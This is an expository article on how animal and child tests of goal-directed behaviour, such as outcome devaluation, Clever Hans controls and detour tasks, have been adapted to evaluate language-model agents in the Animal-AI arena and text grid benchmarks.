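# Animal and Infant Tests of Goal-Directed Behavior Applied to Language-Model Agents

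## How animal tests tell goal-directed action from habit

A goal-directed action is one that an agent performs because it expects the action to bring about an outcome it currently values. For example, someone walks to the kitchen because she is thirsty and believes there is water there. A habit is a response that a situation triggers and that persists even when its outcome has lost its value. For example, a week after moving house, someone drives from work to her old address.

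Habit and goal-directed action are hard to tell apart because they usually lead to the same behavior. Rats and infants, unlike adults, cannot say what they were trying to achieve, so comparative psychologists (who compare the minds of different species) and developmental psychologists (who study children) have built experiments in which habit and goal-directed action produce different behavior. Since 2024, researchers have adapted several of these experiments to language-model agents, which are language models that run in a loop with software that executes their outputs as actions and feeds the results back to them. A language model's explanation of what it did is further output from the same model and may have little to do with what produced the action, so experimenters still need evidence from behavior.

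### A belief and a desire

Early experiments seemed to show that animals had no goals in this sense. In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in cages that opened only if the cat did something such as press a lever or pull a string, with food in view outside. *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (Blaisdell, 2008) recounts that the cats at first clawed, bit and squeezed at everything until some movement happened to open the cage. Over repeated trials the useless movements died away and the cats got out faster. Thorndike concluded that the cats were blindly repeating whatever had worked, even though by the last trials they seemed to know what the string was for. On his account, a reward only strengthens the link between a situation and a response, and the cat does not learn that its movement produces the food.

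Edward Tolman, a later American psychologist, thought this implausible and looked for signs that rats expect particular outcomes. In one experiment from his laboratory, rats ran a maze nine times for bran mash, which they liked, and on the tenth run found sunflower seeds, which they liked less. On the eleventh run they slowed down. Tolman took this as evidence that the rats had come to expect bran mash. Blaisdell points out a gap in the argument from several experiments of this type. The rats had already found the new food at the end of the maze before they slowed down, so the poor meal could have weakened the running response directly, as Thorndike described, without any expectation.

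In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued that evidence of goal-directed action must show that the action depends on both a belief that it causes the outcome and a current desire for that outcome. A rat has no reason to press a lever if it wants food but doesn't know that the lever produces it, or if it knows this but doesn't want the food. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) restates a further requirement of the 1990 argument, that the belief and desire must interact rationally to produce the action.

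Each criterion has its own experiment. To test for the belief, the experimenter changes what the action causes and leaves the outcome as desirable as before. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla did this in work that Blaisdell describes. Their rats could press a lever or pull a chain, and one action earned sugar solution while the other earned pellets. Once the rats responded steadily, the experimenters began to deliver one of the foods for free as well. The rats then cut back on the action that earned that food and kept up the other as before. To test for the desire, the experimenter leaves the causal link alone, makes the outcome worthless after training, and checks whether the trained action stops. This is called outcome devaluation.

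"Belief" and "desire" are used in a minimal sense here, and neither implies that a rat deliberates or is conscious of its reasons. The test requires that one internal state represent the consequence of the action, that another reflect its current value, and that the behavior depend on both. De Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, argue that theories built only from learned associations between actions and outcomes can capture this belief-desire psychology.

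### The devaluation experiment of 1981

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) set the pattern for these tests. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one type of food and received another type regardless of what they did. The two foods came on separate days in one version of the experiment and alternated within each session in another.

Adams and Dickinson then devalued one food for each group. They gave the experimental group an aversion to the food that the lever had earned, and the control group an aversion to the free food. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the method. The rats ate the earned food, sucrose pellets, and then received an injection of lithium chloride that made them ill. The researchers repeated this several times,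 until the rats ate fewer pellets. Blaisdell stresses that this took place away from the lever, so the rats could not connect pressing with feeling sick.

Finally the rats went back to the lever, and this time pressing produced nothing.

| Stage | Experimental group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Pressing earns food A; food B comes free | Pressing earns food A; food B comes free |
| Devaluation | Illness follows food A | Illness follows food B |
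| Test | Lever present, no food | Lever present, no food |
| Result | Fewer presses | More presses |

The experimental group pressed less than the control group in both versions. The experimental rats had learned that pressing the lever brings pellets and, in a separate place, that the pellets are now disgusting, but they had never pressed the lever and received a disgusting pellet. A rat that had learned only to press when in the box would have had no reason to press less. The rats that cut back must have combined the two lessons, which they could do only if they remembered that pressing produced pellets.

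The control group was important because a comparison with healthy rats would have left other explanations open. The poisoned rats might have pressed less because they felt weak, or because repeated sickness had put them off food in general. But the control rats had also acquired an aversion, to a different food from the same experiment, and they kept pressing. Adams and Dickinson then checked that the aversions were equally strong in the two groups, using later tests in which the rats relearned to respond for food. The remaining difference between the groups was which food they had an aversion to.

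Colwill and Rescorla strengthened the case in 1985 by testing two actions in the same animal. Each rat learned to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, and the experimenters then paired one of the foods with a mild toxin. When given a choice between the two actions, rats cut back on the one that had earned the poisoned food, while the other changed little. General malaise or loss of motivation would have reduced both. Blaisdell regards this as more compelling evidence than the 1981 result because it shows that a rat keeps track of which action leads to which food.

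### Why the test gives no reward

Experimenters withhold the food during the test because, if pressing still delivered pellets, a rat with an aversion to them would press, taste something revolting and press less afterwards. Thorndike's cats could have done the same, since a bad result alone would weaken the response. The experimenter would not learn whether the rat had the pellet in mind before it pressed. The same gap weakened Tolman's maze experiment.

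The point has an exact counterpart in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that deals with agents that learn from reward. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, set out the two standard designs. A model-free agent stores a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. The usual rule for updating it is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

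Here R is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the situation it has landed in, η sets how fast it learns, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The stored value changes only after the agent acts and something happens. A model-based agent instead keeps a model of what each action leads to, along with an estimate of what each result is worth, and calculates from these when it has to choose. For a single lever press the calculation comes down to

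value of pressing = probability that pressing yields a pellet × current value of a pellet

A model-based agent calculates the value of pressing the lever from the current value of the pellet, so when illness lowers the pellet's value, the value of pressing drops before the rat touches the lever again. A model-free agent's stored value for pressing stays where training left it. In the unrewarded test, the reward R is zero for every rat, so stored values would fall at the same rate in both groups. If the groups differ from the start of the test, the difference must come from model-based calculation.

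An experiment by Balleine and colleagues shows that the result of a test can depend on whether the outcome is delivered during it. Sixteen thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. Half received lithium chloride, which causes illness, immediately after drinking the solution, so they learned to associate the sugar with the illness. The other half received it six hours later, too late to form that association. The next day, in a test without sugar, the immediate group performed the second action less than the other group but the first action just as often. Two days after that, in a session with sugar, they soon reduced both actions. An experimenter who had run only the session with sugar would have concluded that the first action also depended on the value of the outcome.

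The same work suggests that a rat may keep pressing after the illness either out of habit or because it still wants the food, not yet having learned that the food is now unpleasant. Dickinson and his colleagues believe that a rat often has to taste the food again after the illness to learn this. In a second experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again did reduce the opening action. Rescorla disputed that the extra taste is always necessary, and he found devaluation effects without it. Because continued pressing could have either cause, researchers usually check separately that the animal now refuses the reward.

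### When an action becomes a habit

A response is a habit if it persists when the animal would refuse the food. For example, a rat with a lever-pressing habit keeps pressing for pellets it would leave uneaten. The test can therefore identify habits as well as goal-directed actions, and Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, calls it the main method for identifying habits.

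Actions generally turn into habits with practice, but the amount of practice alone is a poor guide to whether an action has become a habit. Bouton reports that when rats can press a lever at any time during a long session, about 360 pairings of press and pellet can be enough to produce a habit. His own group trained rats to press only while a 30-second tone was on. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 pairings, the rats still pressed less once the pellets had been devalued, so the action was still goal-directed. This was partly because of how predictable the reward was. Rats that could earn at least one pellet in every tone formed a habit, while rats that earned pellets in only half the tones did not, even though the experimenters had matched the total number of rewards. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward becomes certain. But when the cue was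 a lever that slid into the box at the start of each trial, rats formed habits under both schedules, and he says he cannot fully explain why.

"Habit" and "goal-directed" therefore describe a particular response after a particular history of training, not a type of animal, and the same rat can have both kinds of response. An observer cannot tell which kind a response is from the training record or from how smooth and purposeful the behavior looks.

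### Why success alone proves little

The best-known example of a misleading success is Clever Hans, a horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. His owner, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited him in Berlin in the early 1900s. Observers looked for a trick and found none, and Hans could often answer strangers in von Osten's absence. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see the questioner. When the questioner did not know the answer or stood out of sight, the correct answers largely disappeared. Von Osten was honest, but Hans could not do arithmetic. He was responding to tiny movements that people made without noticing as the taps reached the right number.

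Pfungst introduced a control condition, a changed version of a task on which rival explanations of success predict different behavior. A horse that calculates should do equally well whether or not the questioner knows the answer, whereas a horse that reads the questioner should fail when the questioner doesn't know it. On the original task, both horses would tap the right number however often it was repeated. The free food in the 1981 experiment likewise separates two explanations of the rat's behavior: that it no longer wants what the lever brings, and that it has been ill.

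Some years before Hans became famous, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule for such cases, now known as Morgan's canon. An observer should not explain an action by a higher mental ability if a simpler one would account for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* classes the canon among the field's principles of simplicity and lists the status of those principles as one of the field's important issues. The canon's status is open to doubt because it assigns the burden of proof without showing that the simpler explanation is true. An observer who applied only the canon would see no difference between Thorndike's cat and a rat that acts on its expectations, and it took an experiment to show one.

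Behavior in an animal's natural surroundings is especially poor evidence that the animal is pursuing a goal. Heyes and Dickinson argue that evolution fits animals to their usual surroundings, so even a reflex will look sensible there. In their example, a pigeon learns that a small visual signal predicts food and starts pecking at the signal, which looks like an attempt to get the food. The experimenter then changes the rule so that a peck cancels the food. At first the bird pecks on every trial and gets nothing. The pecking fades because the signal no longer predicts food, but once the bird stops pecking, food follows the signal again and the pecking returns. The pigeon in their figure goes through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

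The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that an animal in this position might still reasonably believe that its approach works. Chicks in a similar experiment reached a food bowl on perhaps 30% of attempts, which might be enough to sustain the belief. Heyes and Dickinson replied that the cycle rules this out, because the pecking returns just after the bird has been getting food by not pecking. That seems a good answer for the pigeon. Allen and Bekoff also doubted that any single experiment could refute a claim about an animal's goals. Heyes and Dickinson partly agree, since they accept that an experimenter may manipulate the wrong thing. Rats trained for sugar solution while hungry change their behavior when thirsty only if they have previously tasted the solution while thirsty. An experimenter who did not know this would wrongly conclude that the rats had no goal.

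### How a language-model agent works, and how benchmarks score it

A language model takes in text and produces text, and a programmer can make it an agent by adding a loop. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) used a simple loop to have models stack virtual blocks. The model first receives general instructions and a task. It can then reason in writing at any length before it gives a command in a fixed format, for instance to measure block a or to put block a on block b. Software extracts the command, carries it out in the simulated world and returns a description of the new state, and the model writes again. The model itself usually does not change during this process. Its earlier actions and observations are available only as text in its context window, which is the text it can take into account when it writes the next step.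 The interface is everything between the model and the task, including the prompt, the format of the observations, the permitted commands, the memory and the step limit. It can affect the result just as the design of a cage can affect an animal test.

Most benchmarks for language-model agents score whether the task got done, such as whether the repaired program passes its tests or the right item ends up in the shopping basket. This is a sensible measure for anyone who wants the work done, but it doesn't show why the agent acted as it did. Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his questioners' unintentional cues, also did well when judged only on his answers. Similarly, an agent that books a flight as instructed gets the same score whether it booked because the user wanted to travel or because such exchanges usually end in a booking. Only a changed version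 of the task can distinguish the two explanations, for example one in which the agent learns halfway through that the trip is off.

In 2019, before language-model agents were common, Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues observed in *The Animal-AI Environment* that most game-like challenges then used for AI specified a task to complete but not a particular ability to measure. They contrasted these with animal experiments, which normally require the ability under study, assume only skills the animal is known to have, and remove or control for other routes to success, such as an odor trail in a maze.

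Everitt and colleagues also separate goals from scores, but they define "goal-directedness" differently, as how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal it has been given. By that definition, a weak model that does its best is more goal-directed than a strong one that doesn't. One of their measures was how many times a model chose to re-measure a block before estimating its height, since each further measurement adds a little accuracy. They note that language models sometimes fall into a loop and repeat their last output, so a long run of measurements may reflect either persistence or mere repetition.

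## The Animal-AI environment: language models against children and trained agents

Animal-AI is a simulated laboratory in which a computer program takes the place of the animal. Beyret and colleagues released it in 2019 so that AI researchers could use tasks from comparative psychology, such as mazes, barriers, hidden food and simple tools. Developers trained agents for it, and children later played some of the same tasks as a computer game. In 2024, researchers connected three language models to it.

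### The arena

The agent is a ball one unit wide in a square arena 40 units across. It sees the arena from its own position. At each time step it can move forward or backward, turn six degrees left or right, do both at once, or do nothing. It can climb ramps and push blocks, but it cannot jump or pick anything up.

Colored balls stand in for food. Green balls add points and end the attempt, yellow balls add points and let it continue, and red balls subtract points and end it. Larger balls count for more. A red zone on the floor subtracts a point and ends the attempt, while an orange zone subtracts points for as long as the agent stays on it. The agent also loses 1/T points at each step of an attempt that lasts at most T steps, so an agent that touches nothing finishes with −1. The 2023 version of *The Animal-AI Environment* compares this steady loss to withholding food from laboratory animals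 before an experiment so that they will want to eat.

Experimenters build tasks out of walls, tunnels, ramps and blocks. They can make a wall transparent, switch off the lights, or freeze the agent at the start so that it watches something happen before it can move. Each task has a pass mark. In a six-armed maze, for example, the agent passes only if it collects all six pieces of food in time.

### A competition with hidden tests

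In 2019 the developers ran a competition called the Animal-AI Olympics. They gave entrants the arena and all the objects, and told them the tests would be problems that animals can solve, but kept the tests secret.

An experiment by Beyret and colleagues shows why secrecy mattered. They trained one agent on mazes of two rows and two columns until it solved 99% of them. The same agent solved 78% of three-by-three mazes, 55% of irregular mazes and 41% of circular ones. A second agent, which had trained only among randomly placed walls and had never seen a maze, solved 39% of the circular mazes. The first agent's near-perfect score mostly reflected practice with one type of maze. An experimenter who had tested it only on that type would have credited it with a general skill at navigation.

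More than 60 agents entered the competition, and most used deep reinforcement learning. The organizers later published the tests as the Animal-AI Testbed, which has 300 tasks with three variants each. The 900 variants fall into ten levels of 90, from simple food retrieval to causal reasoning.

Each level is named for the ability it was designed to test, but an agent can sometimes pass without that ability. The journal version of *The Animal-AI Environment* reports later runs of several other agents on all 900 tasks. One agent followed hand-written rules for steering by the objects it detected in front of it. It did well at level 7, "internal modelling", where the lights go out and the agent is supposed to rely on a plan. It would have placed 27th in a field of 64. Dreamer-v3, a learning system that builds a model of its surroundings, would have placed 25th, even though it had trained on one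 variant of every task in the testbed. An agent that moved at random would have placed 60th.

The testbed also leaves out outcome devaluation, the central test of goal-directed action. Its tasks instead measure abilities an agent needs to reach a goal, such as finding a way around a wall or remembering where food went.

### Children in the arena

Beyret and colleagues put human performance on the tests at close to 100%. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, checked this with children aged 6 to 10. They picked four tasks at random from each of the ten levels and turned them into an online game that the children played at home with the arrow keys. The children watched a two-minute video, practiced for as long as they liked, and had twice as much time per task as the agents. Fifty-nine finished all 40 tasks. The researchers left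 out seven who did badly at level 1, some of whom may have had a browser crash, and compared the other 52 with 30 agents from the competition.

On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents earned 34%. Nobody can earn 100%, because points start falling as soon as a task begins, but the children's average was also below the average pass mark. The tasks were therefore harder for people than their designers had assumed, although at least six children solved each one.

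| Level | What the agent has to do | Chance that an agent outscores a child |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Food retrieval | Reach food in an open arena | 35% |
| 2. Preferences | Choose the more rewarding option | 43% |
| 3. Static obstacles | Get around or over walls, ramps and tunnels | 3% |
| 4. Avoidance | Reach food without touching harmful zones | 17% |
| 5. Spatial reasoning and support | Work out where unseen food must be, or knock food off a ledge | 13% |
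| 6. Generalization | Solve earlier types of task in new colors | 10% |
| 7. Internal modelling | Solve earlier types of task while the lights go off | 19% |
| 8. Object permanence and working memory | Find food that has passed out of sight | 5% |
| 9. Numerosity | Choose the larger amount of food | 14% |
| 10. Causal reasoning | Use an object as a tool to get food | 25% |

The last column gives the chance that an agent picked at random from the 30 scored higher than a child picked at random, with a tie counting as half. 50% would mean the groups did equally well. The differences at levels 1 and 2 were not statistically significant. At level 10 the gap is small because the children did badly too.

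Some of the agents' failures look like those of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but failed when he could not see his questioner. The agents' scores on a simple food-finding task changed markedly when the walls and floor had unusual colors, even though color has no bearing on how to reach the food. Voudouris and colleagues suspect that the agents had learned shortcuts tied to how the arena usually looked.

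The children's scores also reflected more than reasoning. Age made no clear difference to how well they did. The children fell loosely into two groups by their pattern of scores, and the groups differed in how often they played joystick-controlled video games. Skill with the controls evidently helped, which matters for the language models because their controls were much worse.

### Three language models in 2024

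In *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro control the agent. All three are vision-language models, which take images and text as input. Their setup, LLM-AAI, used the same 40 tasks that the children had played.

Asking a model for a decision at every time step would have cost too much, so the models wrote short scripts with three commands. "Go" moves the agent forward or backward a given number of units, "Turn" rotates it a given number of degrees, and "Think" lets the model write out its reasoning without affecting the arena. The software ran each script to the end, then returned a single image and the agent's remaining health, a running indicator of its score. The model could see its earlier scripts and images from the same attempt, and it could send at most 30 scripts per attempt.

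The prompt explained the objects and commands and gave some strategy hints, such as that food might be behind the agent. None of the models was specially trained for the arena. Each model attempted every task three times, for a total of 12 attempts per level, because its answers varied even at the setting meant to keep them constant. The researchers compared the models' pass rates with those of all 59 children who had finished and of the ten best agents from the competition.

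The models passed some tasks at levels 1 and 2, and occasionally one at levels 5, 6 and 8. They did not beat the top ten trained agents at any level, and came close only at levels 3, 8, 9 and 10, at very low pass rates. The children did better than the models at every level. The middle half of the children's scores overlapped with the models' scores only at levels 4, 5, 9 and 10, where the models passed very few tasks.

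The children had seen a video of the game, but the models had only read a description, so in a second experiment the researchers added a worked example to the prompt. It was a complete run of a tutorial level, with images, scripts and comments, and it showed what the hazards looked like and how to push boxes out of the way. The researchers tested this prompt only on levels 1 to 3 because the models had passed almost nothing at the later levels.

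The example made no notable difference overall. Claude did slightly worse at level 1, better at level 2 and the same at level 3. Gemini stayed the same at level 1 and got worse at levels 2 and 3. GPT-4o stayed the same at level 1 and improved at levels 2 and 3, reaching the lower part of the children's range at level 3. With 12 attempts per level, one extra pass raises the rate by eight percentage points, so these mixed results could easily come from chance. They do suggest that unfamiliarity with the objects was not the models' main difficulty.

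These results come from older models, and a search of preprints in October 2026 found no Animal-AI runs with models released in 2025 or 2026. Researchers have tested later models on other visual tasks. *VisGym* (2026) tests twelve vision-language models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, in interactive environments. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (Gao, Pi and colleagues, 2025) draws on comparative psychology to test how well such models perceive simulated scenes and predict what will happen in them. Neither paper used the tasks that the children played, so their results don't show how a current model would compare with a ten-year-old in the Animal-AI arena.

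### Did the models lack physical common sense?

Mecattaf and colleagues conclude that language models may lack some of the physical common sense that children have, which is the ability to perceive and predict how objects behave and to act on those predictions. They are right to be cautious, because although the models clearly did worse than the children, they also played a harder version of the game.

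The children and the trained agents chose an action at every step and saw the result immediately, whereas a language model had to commit to a whole movement in advance. In many attempts the agent almost lined up with the food, drove past it and had to turn around. The prompt made fine steering harder by telling the models not to turn by less than 25 degrees. For example, an agent heading 12 degrees to one side of a ball 20 units away would pass about four units from the ball's center if it drove straight on, and the agent is only one unit wide. The model could correct its aim by turning 42 degrees toward the ball and then 30 back, or it could drive halfway and look again, as the prompt advised for distant food, but corrections used up scripts.

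In one level 1 task, the agent has to collect ten yellow balls while avoiding ten red ones. The limit of thirty scripts allows three per yellow ball. Because the models were instructed to turn and move in separate scripts, they had only one script per ball left for looking around or correcting a mistake. A model could therefore fail the task even if it had correctly located every ball. Children using the arrow keys had a time limit but no limit on the number of movements.

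The models also missed things that the other players could see. If an agent turned 180 degrees in one script, the model received an image only at the end and could miss a ball at 90 degrees. This is potentially worse at level 8, where food may roll behind a wall while the agent watches. If the food disappears between two images, the model has no evidence of where it went, and its failure would look just like a failure of object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight.

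The hardest levels produce a floor effect, meaning they are so difficult for everyone tested that the scores cannot show who is better. A model that passes none of 12 independent attempts could still have a true pass rate of about 20%. The uncertainty here is greater because the 12 attempts consisted of only four tasks, each attempted three times. The rough match between the models and the trained agents at level 10 is therefore not evidence that the two had similar abilities.

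The best evidence for the researchers' interpretation is the decline from one level to the next. The same clumsy controls were good enough for some tasks at levels 1 and 2, so the later failures may have come from the reasoning that later levels require. But poor steering would produce much the same decline, because going around a wall takes more turns and more scripts than crossing an open floor.

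To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could give the model a control task that requires the same turns and distances as a hard task but contains no physical puzzle, for example by marking the route on the floor. If the model can follow the marked route but fails when it has to work out the route, it has a problem with reasoning. If it fails both tasks, the experiment has mainly measured steering. Mecattaf and colleagues suggest other remedies, such as letting the model choose every movement or first training it on simple navigation. Until someone runs such a test, it remains unclear why the models in the 2024 study failed with this interface.

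The unequal preparation adds to the doubt. The children could practice before the test and improve over the 40 tasks, whereas the models began each task with no memory of the last one. The trained agents had spent millions of time steps in the arena, and the competition's winner had trained for 70 million. This makes them a demanding standard for a model with no experience of the arena, but long training doesn't explain why the children, who hadn't trained for long either, did so well.

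### Estimating abilities from passes and failures

Agents with similar total scores can differ widely in ability. The competition's top two agents, Trrrrr and ironbar, each earned about 49% of the available points on the children's 40 tasks. At level 1, ironbar ranked at the 97th percentile of the children and Trrrrr at the 46th. At level 6, where the colors change, ironbar fell to the 1st percentile and Trrrrr to the 18th.

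Scores for each level are more informative, but most tasks require several abilities at once. An agent that fails to fetch food from behind a wall may not realize the food still exists, may have forgotten which wall it is behind, or may be unable to steer around the wall. If the same agent passes difficult tests of memory and steering, the first explanation becomes more likely. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) turned this reasoning into a statistical method in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*.

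They begin by recording what each task demands. For simple food-finding tasks they used the size of the food, its distance, whether it lay to the left or right, and whether it was behind the agent. They then assume that every agent has a certain navigation ability, a certain visual ability, a preference for turning left or right, and a level of unexplained noise. In simplified form, the navigation part of the model is

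margin = navigation ability − difficulty of the food's distance and position + effect of left-right preference

chance of navigating successfully = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

When ability and difficulty are equal and there is no left-right effect, the margin is zero and the chance is 50%. The chance of seeing the food depends in the same way on visual ability and the size of the food. Apart from noise, the two combine as

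chance of passing = chance of navigating successfully × chance of seeing the food

The model multiplies the two chances because one ability cannot make up for the other. An agent that would navigate successfully 90% of the time but sees the food only half the time should pass about 45% of such tasks.

The researchers run the calculation backward to infer an agent's abilities from its passes and failures. They start with a wide range of possible values for each ability and give more weight to values that make those results likely. Suppose an agent reaches large balls at any distance but misses small ones even when they are close. Poor navigation would make its success with distant balls unlikely, so the calculation attributes the failures to poor vision. Each estimate has a margin of error, which shrinks as the agent attempts more tasks that differ in useful ways.

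Burden and colleagues applied this method to 68 competition agents and 69 simple tasks. One agent, Juohmaru, passed 54% of the tasks and had an estimated navigation ability of 2.50, give or take 1.08, on a scale up to 5.3. It failed more often as the food got smaller, farther away or harder to face, as the model predicts. Another agent, sparklemotion, showed no such pattern in its failures, and the method gave it low abilities and more noise. For agents that passed between 20% and 70% of tasks, the estimates predicted results on a held-back fifth of the tasks better than the agent's overall pass rate did. Agents that passed or failed nearly every task left little variation to predict.

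The method could help with the language models if researchers also used it to estimate the ability to steer by script, with tasks that require different degrees of precision. The existing 40 tasks are probably too few. Burden and colleagues used 69 tasks to estimate only two abilities, and they warn that estimating many at once requires many more tasks.

Object permanence was a harder case because nobody knows which real agents have it, so the estimates can't be checked. The researchers instead invented 30 agents with known abilities. One team wrote the agents' ability profiles and simulated their results on a large set of object-permanence tasks. A second team, which had not seen the profiles, tried to recover them from the passes and failures. They used a model that now also included memory, ramps, platforms and dangerous zones, and in which a task was harder the longer the food was out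 of sight and the more places it could be.

The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. It was especially good at recognizing agents that had object permanence but failed for some other reason, such as being unable to handle a particular obstacle. It made mistakes when the model left out an important factor. For example, one artificial agent tracked hidden food reliably only when the food was under a cup, but the model did not distinguish cup tasks from the others, so the team concluded that the agent lacked object permanence.

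The method also failed to spot the agents that the researchers called fraudsters, which followed a simple rule such as going to where the food was last visible. This rule often leads to the food, so a fraudster passes many of the same tasks as an agent that knows the food still exists. If two agents pass and fail the same tasks, a more elaborate calculation cannot tell them apart. The experimenter has to add tasks on which the rule leads to the wrong place, such as one where the food keeps rolling behind a wall and stops far from where it disappeared.

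## Detour problems: moving away from a goal in order to reach it

In a detour task, the subject must move away from a goal to reach it. A dog that sees food through a fence, for example, has to turn away from the food and run around the end of the fence. A subject that only moves toward what it wants will fail, but one that can work out where its movements lead may succeed. In the Animal-AI arena, trained agents fell furthest behind children at the level with walls, ramps and tunnels.

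### Why a visible goal makes the task harder

Animals tend to head straight for a goal they can see, which some researchers call the "perceptual magnet" effect. *Companion Cats Show No Effect of Trial-and-Error Learning Compared to Dogs* (2022) reviews the evidence for it. Dogs and cats both find an opaque barrier easier to get around than a transparent one, even though the route is the same, because the opaque barrier hides the food and so weakens the pull toward it.

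Another possible reason is that a transparent barrier is harder to recognize as a barrier. But chickens and dogs find a detour easier when the food is farther behind the barrier, and moving the food back does not make the barrier more obvious. This suggests that the pull of the food is at least part of the difficulty. If so, the task requires inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a strong or practiced response when it no longer fits. Assistance dogs, bred and trained for self-control, did better than pet dogs on a detour task when the reward was especially exciting.

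Besides holding back, the animal may have to keep track of a goal it can no longer see. In one experiment, most jumping spiders reached a target on top of a pole that they could see from where they started, even though the only route was roundabout and they could not see the target along the way.

In the experiment with cats and dogs, the researchers put food in the inner corner of a V-shaped mesh fence with sides 1.5 meters long and released each animal one meter from the outside of the corner. The 53 cats and 38 small dogs each had three one-minute trials. Dogs reached the food faster than cats, and only the dogs got faster with practice. Dogs also tended to go around the side that had worked before, while the cats' choice of side did not depend on their earlier successes. The researchers traced a route around the fence with a laser pointer for some animals, but this made no difference.

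A dog that runs left because left worked last time may be repeating a rewarded response, as Thorndike's cats did. Its first trial is therefore better evidence of problem-solving than its third. The study's comparison of dogs and cats is less reliable, since the researchers tested the cats at home and the dogs in a laboratory.

### Frogs at a fence

*Towards the Self-constructive Brain* (Corbacho, 2018) describes experiments in which frogs could see a worm through a fence with gaps too narrow for them. When the fence was 10 cm wide, the frogs went around it without any training. When it was 20 cm wide, they went straight to the point nearest the worm and repeatedly pushed at the fence. After several trials, they sidestepped around the wide fence from the start.

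Corbacho explains the effect of the fence's width without supposing that the frog plans a route. The worm attracts the frog toward a range of directions centered on the worm, the fence repels it from the directions the fence covers, and the frog's brain adds the two. Enough attraction remains just beyond the ends of a narrow fence for the frog to head there, but the attraction beyond the ends of a wide fence is too weak. On this account, even a successful detour around the narrow fence could be an automatic result of the layout.

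The frog's learning is harder to interpret. In Corbacho's computer model, the frog predicts the result of each movement and adjusts when the prediction is wrong. But a frog could also learn to sidestep at the sight of a fence because sidestepping had brought it worms, without predicting the result. An experimenter could test between these explanations by lengthening the fence on the side the frog had learned to use. A frog that anticipates where its steps lead should switch to the other side, while a frog with a fixed response should sidestep as before and run into the fence.

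*Active Causal Structure Learning with Latent Variables* (De los Riscos and Corbacho, 2024) describes a simulated robot that faces a detour problem without ever having encountered a see-through barrier. The robot does not use a language model. When its movements produce surprising results, it adds a hidden cause to its model of the world and recalculates what each action will do.

### The cylinder task

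The cylinder task is a small detour problem that experimenters can give to many species. The animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube with open ends. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube and records whether the animal still reaches through an open end or bumps into the wall in front of the food. In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues gave the task to 36 species to compare their inhibitory control.

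The opaque tube ensures that an animal that fails with the transparent tube already knows how to get the food, but it doesn't control for experience or hunger. An animal that has lived around glass or clear plastic may have learned that it can't reach through it, and will pass without having to suppress an urge to reach straight for the food. A very hungry animal may lunge at food that a well-fed one would approach calmly. *Companion Cats* lists motivation and rearing conditions among the factors that affect detour performance. A difference in score between two species could therefore come from differences in experience or hunger.

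### Detours in a written grid

*LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani and colleagues, 2025) gives language models a text version of the detour problem. The model reads a description of a square room that lists the position of every object, and it must reach a red ball by turning left, turning right or moving forward one cell at a time. The prompt says that the model cannot enter an occupied cell. The model writes its whole plan in one response, and software then carries it out. Because the model gets no feedback along the way, it is not acting as an agent in the sense used here.

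Malek and colleagues measured how far each layout forces a model off the direct path:

required detour = number of actions in the reference plan − fewest actions possible if nothing were in the way

The reference plan comes from a hand-written program, OmniBot, which solves every layout. Its plans are close to the shortest possible, though in rare cases a model found a shorter one.

A small case is easy to calculate by hand. The diagram below shows three rows of an 8 × 8 room. The agent, A, is facing right. It has to stand next to the red ball, R, and face it, but a grey ball, G, is in the way.

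```
.  .  .  .  .  .
.  A  .  G  .  R
.  .  .  .  .  .
```

Without the grey ball, the agent could move forward three times and finish in front of the red ball. With the grey ball in the way, the shortest plan is forward, left, forward, right, forward, forward, forward, right. The agent goes up to the top row, passes above the grey ball, stops directly above the red ball and turns down to face it. This takes eight actions instead of three, so the required detour is five extra actions (three turns and two steps). The step up to the top row takes the agent from three cells away from the red ball to four, so an agent that only took steps bringing it closer would get stuck at the grey ball.

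Malek and colleagues tested seven models on 320 layouts, with three attempts at each. The rooms ranged from 8 × 8 to 32 × 32 cells and contained between 4 and 180 other objects. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the model reached the red ball.

| Required detour | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
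| 0–3 actions | 99% | 88% | 96% | 53% | 32% | 13% |
| 4–8 actions | 69% | 69% | 56% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 9–16 actions | 17% | 39% | 18% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 17 or more actions | 5% | 29% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

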